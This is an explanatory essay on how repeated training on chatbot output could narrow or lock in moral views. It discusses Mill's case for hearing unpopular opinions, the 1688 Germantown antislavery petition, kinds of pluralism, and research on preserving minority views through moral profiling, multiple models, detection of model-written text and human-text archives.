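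Some apparent changes are only noise, because a model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. The same paper reports that in one well-known comparison of GPT versions, a single version's repeated answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that chatbots change frequently and that nobody can later recover the answers earlier versions would have given. It calls for systems that question the models on many topics every day or week. Without records of the answers, it will be hard to tell in 2040 which values came from the chatbots of the early 2020s.

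### When persistence is a choice

Developers could also preserve early models' values on purpose, or as a side effect of wanting consistent products. A company might require each new model to answer moral questions the same way as the last one, reuse old preference data, or let an approved model grade its successors. Each new model would then be trained toward the early values, and adding new human text to the training data would not weaken them.

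We can add such a target to the averaging model. Suppose post-training moves each new model halfway from the minority share its training text would produce to 2%, the first model's share. If half the training text is human and people move 5% of the way towards the model each generation, the minority share eventually settles at 2% both among people and in the model, compared with 9.3% without a target. The remaining gap halves about every 21 generations. If another 5% of people form their views independently each generation, as before, the share settles at 6.8% among people and 3.6% in the model.

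A target like this entrenches values more reliably than accidental feedback does, but it is also easier to undo, because the company can rewrite the target and the next model will move towards the new one. Undoing it becomes harder if the people who decide on revisions depend on the system they are revising. Claude's input on its own constitution is one example. People whom a company consults may also have taken some of their views from its chatbot. A revision could then confirm the old values even though everyone involved was free to change them.

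Developers may not make this choice alone. If a government or a few large customers insisted on one standard of acceptable moral answers, competing companies would all train their models to meet it, and switching chatbots would no longer expose people to a different outlook. Political pressure can also push models away from their earlier values. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* asks how chatbots have changed in response to politics in Washington, and whether developers of new, more conservative chatbots have succeeded in making them less liberal.

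Such attempts also test for lock-in. If a model kept returning to the old profile despite its developers' serious efforts to move it, that would suggest that something was holding the profile in place. Grok's result in *PoliticsBench* is hard to interpret as such a test. Its scores varied nearly four times as much across scenarios as those of most other models, so its average near the centre came from a mix of liberal and conservative answers rather than from a settled position.

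## Which minority moral views should stay represented, and how could they be?

A moral view can be in the minority because few people hold it, because few texts express it, or because raters dislike it. A view can be in the minority in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a country has a million adults, and 1,000 of them belong to a society that campaigns for kind lies to dying patients. Each member writes 50 texts on the subject, while everyone else writes half a text on average. The society then produces about 9% of the texts with 0.1% of the adults. Meanwhile, 15% of adults might think that a doctor may lie only if the patient asked in advance, but write so seldom that their view appears in 1% of texts. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would give the society's answer nine times as often as the answer held by that 15%.

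Raters can turn a majority view into a minority one. "Never" might be the majority answer to a moral question, both among people and in texts, but raters might find it harsh and choose a different answer 60% of the time when they see both. If 90% of a model's answers were "never" and each new model learned only from the raters' choices, that share would fall below half in 12 rounds.

The remedy depends on why a view is over- or underrepresented. Developers could seek out people who hold a common view but rarely publish, give less weight to text from a small group that publishes a lot, or recruit different raters if the ratings cause the imbalance. Adding more text of the usual kind would help only the small group that already publishes a lot.

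It also matters which kind of representation we want to preserve. A model can endorse a view, which means giving it as its own answer at least some of the time. It can also state a view fairly when asked, without agreeing with it. One test of fairness is whether people who hold the view would accept the statement as their own. A view may also survive only in an archive, where it influences nobody until someone looks for it.

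### Mill's case for hearing unpopular views

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gives three reasons for letting people hear unpopular opinions. An opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it because they are sure it is false assumes they can't be wrong. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. And even if it is false, Mill thinks that people who never have to answer it will hold the accepted view as a dogma and forget the reasons for it.

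All three apply to the doctor question. The conditional answer might be correct. The "never" camp might be right about lying in general but overlook the possibility that patients can give up their right to the truth. Or the conditional answer might be wrong, and explaining why would force the "never" camp to decide whether honesty is something doctors owe to patients or a duty that no patient can waive.

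Mill considers the objection that governments must act on fallible judgments when they levy taxes or go to war, so they may also ban opinions they believe to be harmful. He replies that we can reasonably treat an opinion as true if everyone has been free to challenge it and nobody has refuted it, which is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent a challenge. People can trust their judgment only because they can correct their errors, which requires hearing opposing arguments. He notes that even the Roman Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares someone a saint.

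Some people defend a ban on disputing a belief by saying that the belief is useful, whether or not it is true. Mill answers that people can also be wrong about what is useful, so claims about usefulness need open discussion too. The same reply applies to a developer who leaves a view out of a model's answers because it seems harmful rather than false.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gives a modern version of the case, arguing that rare examples can teach us about the whole, that rare events can have large effects, and that many groups are rare in the record because other people excluded or ignored them. The first two arguments draw mostly on science, engineering and business, where unusual results and customers often lead to discoveries. They apply less easily to moral views, which can't be tested in a comparable way. The third applies directly, because a group's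 absence from the record is no evidence against its members' beliefs.

### A forgotten petition against slavery

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote the first formal petition against slavery in the American colonies. They argued from the Golden Rule that colonists had no right to capture people, sell them and separate them from their families. Their local Quaker meeting considered the issue fundamental but too difficult to judge, and sent the petition to a higher meeting, which sent it higher still. None of the meetings approved or rejected it. In 1776, the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia banned its members from owning slaves.

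Mill's examples include the execution of Socrates, but the Germantown petition is closer to what happens in a language model. The people with authority didn't take the petition up, though nobody punished the four men or destroyed their text.

The petition lay in the Quakers' archives for about 150 years until an antiquarian rediscovered it, and it appeared in print again in 1844. The Quakers had turned against slavery long before then. Opposition to slavery had survived because people such as John Woolman and Anthony Benezet kept arguing for it, and the archived copy had contributed little.

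The reasoning was also easier to lose than the conclusion. Other Quakers wrote protests against slavery over the next few decades, but often on practical or racist grounds, and almost thirty years passed before one of these protests matched the original argument. A count of antislavery texts would not have shown this loss.

Opposition to slavery was not necessarily as rare among people as it was in print. Enslaved people in the Caribbean had revolted many times by 1688, but they had little chance to publish their views. A model trained on the colonists' writing would have treated the petition as a fringe opinion partly because that writing included almost nothing by the people slavery harmed most.

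### The case against preserving every view

Abolition is a misleading example of a rare view, because we chose it knowing how it turned out. Some other rare views are cruel, such as that the suffering of some ethnic group doesn't matter, and others rest on mistakes. We don't know what proportion of rare views deserve to prevail. If one in a hundred did, preserving them all would keep 99 bad views for each good one.

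People may also converge because they have learned something. When abolitionists won the argument, the range of respectable opinion on slavery narrowed, and few people would now call that a loss. A rule that treated every fall in diversity as harm would count the decline of proslavery opinion as harm.

Representing views in proportion to their support isn't obviously the right goal either. The proportions depend on whether the population is a country, the world or a chatbot's users. A model that matched the opinions of Pennsylvania's colonists in 1688 would have defended slavery in most of its answers. If 10% of people held a cruel view, a proportional model would recommend it to one user in ten. It would also give the conditional answer to the doctor question to only one user in 100.

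Mill's supporters can accept much of this. Mill expected fewer doctrines to be disputed as humanity improved, and he welcomed that, though he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponents. But agreement is a sign of learning only if people heard the alternatives and had reasons to reject them. Sharpening makes minority views rarer regardless of the reasons for or against them. For example, sampling at a low temperature makes a cruel 1% view and a wise 1% view rarer by the same factor.

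Critics can reply that Mill was writing about governments and hostile majorities that stop people from speaking, whereas a chatbot that never mentions a view stops nobody from publishing it. They can add that every answer has to leave something out. This is a good reply as long as people read and argue elsewhere. It weakens as they rely more on chatbots, because Mill's argument requires that people hear opposing views, and a right to publish doesn't guarantee that.

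A harder objection is that stating a cruel view fairly may win converts. Mill believed that wrong opinions gradually give way to facts and argument. The experiments with biased writing assistants give some reason to doubt this, since people's attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. But those assistants promoted one side. An answer that presents a cruel view along with the objections to it is closer to what Mill had in mind.

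Mill's argument therefore gives little reason for a model to endorse minority views. It requires that people can hear a view and its best defence, which a model can provide without recommending the view. But people cannot ask about a position they have never heard of, so a model should also raise some minority views unprompted when they bear on the question. Someone has to choose which ones, and a view that thoughtful people defend with reasons, such as the conditional answer, has a better claim to be included than one that is merely rare.

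A general measure of diversity can't determine which minority moral views should stay represented. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity means little until the people affected have said which differences matter to them. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man, and even when the story began with "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse female. A measure of vocabulary or plot could have missed this pattern.

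### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap, which defines distributional pluralism, also describes two other ways for a model to represent many views.

| Kind | What the model does | On the doctor question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the range of reasonable views in a single answer | Explains all three positions and the reasons for each |
| Steerable | Adopts a particular view or value on request | Defends "only if asked" when told to put patients' choices first |
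| Distributional | Gives each view as often as a chosen population does | In 100 answers, says "never" 90 times, "if kind" nine times and "only if asked" once |

Overton pluralism comes closest to what Mill wanted, because every user sees the minority positions. Its weakness is that it can exclude positions outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable to discuss. In 1688, someone listing the reasonable views on slavery might well have left out the Germantown petition's case against it.

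Models also have trouble telling views apart, which makes it harder to use them to check whether an answer covers the full range. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from the debate website Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each argument five times in the style of Reddit comments. They then tested whether models could count the distinct opinions in a mixed paragraph, match rewritten arguments to the originals, and identify which side a passage supported overall.

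The models tended to overestimate the number of opinions, so one might count two wordings of "never" as two positions. They also misread concessions, where a writer grants a point to the other side before disagreeing. The conditional answer is often phrased this way: "Doctors should normally tell the truth, but a patient may ask to be spared." A model that used only the first half would classify this answer as "never".

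Steerable pluralism lets people get a full defence of a view instead of one paragraph in an overview. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) also ask whether a model can express a value at a chosen strength. They call a model steerable if the measured intensity of each value in its answer roughly matches what the user requested. For example, a user might ask for strong concern for patients' freedom and mild concern for tradition.

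Researchers tested ten models on values from four theories and found that the models could follow requests to move toward or away from a value, but not equally well in both directions. Giving Microsoft's Phi-4 a profile of the values a group expressed raised its accuracy in predicting OpinionQA poll answers by religion from 44.5% to 57.4%. This is a useful gain, but more than two in five predictions were still wrong.

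Measuring the results was also difficult. When Kim and colleagues had several models score how strongly a text supported or opposed a value, the scores for the same text differed in sign 48% of the time. Having the models rank texts against one another instead reduced this to 29%. A developer who relied on a single model's scores could easily misjudge whether an answer supported a minority value.

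None of these tests retrained the models on their answers, so the tests can't show whether a model's ability to explain or defend a rare view would persist in later models trained on its output.

### Prompting for a wider range of values

Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method from Russo and colleagues, prompts models with values that people mentioned in similar dilemmas. It aims at distributional pluralism and starts with how often people mention each of 60 values in their reasons, both overall and by topic. For each answer, it then draws a random profile from the topic's distribution. A profile is a short list of weighted values, such as 50% honesty, 30% compassion and 20% freedom. The prompt tells the model to judge the dilemma and explain its verdict using that profile.

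The gap between the models' verdicts and people's narrowed most on the dilemmas that divided people most, falling from 31 percentage points to 5. Within single dilemmas, the variety of values rose from 0.46 to 0.52, about halfway to the human score of 0.57.

The profiles had to be specific to improve on the earlier methods. Russo and colleagues also tried profiles based on six broad moral concerns from psychology, such as fairness, loyalty and care, and these did no better. Preserving the conditional answer would probably also require something more precise than "autonomy", which models already mention too often.

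They tested the method on a single generation of models, but we can estimate its effect in a training loop. Values outside the models' ten favourites made up about 65% of people's mentions, compared with about 18% of the models' mentions without the profiles and 49% with them, or roughly 0.28 and 0.75 of the human rate. Suppose each generation reproduced the values in its training text at those rates, and people wrote half of that text. By the earlier formula for a minority view, these values would settle at about 11% of the models' mentions without the profiles and 39% with them, so the method would reduce the narrowing considerably but still leave these values well below the human rate of 65%.

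The profiles also need new data. Russo and colleagues took theirs from comments on posts from the second half of 2024. Reusing those profiles for decades would preserve the values of that period and miss later ones. Updating them from comments written with chatbots, however, could reintroduce the narrowing. A user also usually gets one answer based on one profile, so Russo and colleagues suggest combining several perspectives in a single reply, as Overton pluralism does.

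### Several models instead of one

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a different approach by retraining groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, over ten rounds. Each group started with the same 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, split randomly and equally among its models. In every round, the models wrote continuations of human passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, then divided them equally among the models as training text for the next round. They then measured each model's perplexity on human-written test text.

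A single model did best at first, when it had more human text to learn from than any model in a larger group, but its perplexity rose quickly in later rounds. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. With larger models of about 350 million parameters, groups of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human text in each round made the groups more alike but did not change the overall pattern.

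Splitting the data also means each model trains on less generated text, which Hodel and West say becomes an advantage once that text is poor. This can't be the whole explanation, because a pair of one OPT model and one GPT-2 model also did better than two copies of the same model with equal amounts of data. Adding similar models didn't prevent the decline.

This is good evidence that variety among models slows the loss of quality, but we can learn little about rare views from perplexity. The spread of scores across passages, which Hodel and West treat as a sign of variety, also narrowed in groups of every size between the first round and the last.

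The random division of text is a further reason for caution. Suppose four models always give the most common answer in their training text. If the texts on the doctor question are divided at random, "never" will almost certainly be the most common answer in every part, and both minority answers will disappear in the first round. If one model learns from a community where most people say "if kind", that answer will make up a quarter of the pooled output. But once that output is shuffled, all four models will learn from the same 75–25 mixture and answer "never", so the community's view lasts only if its model keeps learning from the community's own text.

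Hodel and West's results give some support to separate models of this kind. In a further test, two models, each trained and tested on a different collection of text, did better from the start than a single model that had to cover both collections. Hodel and West suggest subsidising AI systems that serve minority communities and monitoring how similar the leading models are. A community's own model could state the community's views as its members would. But people outside the community might never use it, so it would do more to preserve those views than to spread knowledge of them.

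### Detecting and labelling model-written text

Developers could also protect human text by finding and removing model-written text before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to screen whole collections of documents instead of judging them one at a time. The method measures how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply frequency drops from the most common phrases to the rarest, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. It then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of human text written before generative AI became widespread.

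The error rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. A simple method wrongly flagged human collections about four times as often as intended, which would be about one in five with a target of 5%. A more careful method brought the rate close to the target. The tests were small and used only English text, and the contamination came from a single generation of models or from handwritten templates, so they don't show how well the detection method would work on text from models trained on one another's output.

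The detector's mistakes could harm minority views most. Its score measures distance from a reference sample in any direction, so human writing can raise the score just by being different. Myakala and colleagues checked for false alarms on legal, clinical and computer-code text, which is naturally repetitive. Writing from a religious community that uses many set phrases could also trigger false alarms.

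In an invented example, people wrote 76% of a collection, and 1% of their texts express a minority view. Models reproduce the view at half its share in their training text, and a document-level detector catches 90% of model-written texts. The example shows how much it matters when the detector flags human-written texts by mistake.

| Filter | Minority view's eventual share of the training mix |
|---|---|
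| None | 0.86% |
| Wrongly removes 2% of all human texts | 0.98% |
| Wrongly removes 2% of most human texts but 20% of those expressing the view | 0.80% |

In the last case, the filter raises the human share of the collection to 97% but leaves the minority view rarer than it would have been with no filter. Developers would not see this in the filter's overall accuracy, so they would need to check its false alarms separately for different communities.

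Developers could prevent some of these errors by labelling their models' text when it is generated. One technique is watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the model's choice of words. But a developer who discards all labelled text will also lose the views of people who had a chatbot polish their essays.

### Archives of human text

Keeping human text in the training data has been tested across model generations more than the other measures have. It stabilised average quality in the accumulation experiments, and it limited GPT-2's political drift when the original news articles were balanced. Neither result shows that it preserves rare moral views.

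An archive is more useful if it records each text's origin, including its date, language, community and any help from a model. With those records, developers could keep a community's share of the training text constant as model-written text accumulates. They could also notice that 1,000 prolific authors had written 9% of the texts on a subject. Detectors like SynthSentry need such an archive too, because they compare new text with text that people are known to have written.

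But an archive would repeat the gaps in the existing record unless its curators sought out people who rarely publish. Interviews could help. If 15% of adults hold the conditional view but hardly ever write about it, a few hundred recorded conversations would capture more of their reasoning than another large crawl of the web.

Good records can also conflict with privacy. Russo and colleagues released only the retellings of the Reddit dilemmas, not the full posts, to stop anyone from tracing the people who wrote them. This problem would be worse for an archive of minority moral views, because the people who most need anonymity may be those whose views others dislike. Its curators could restrict access to the original text and publish only general information about the writers, but then fewer developers could train on the text.
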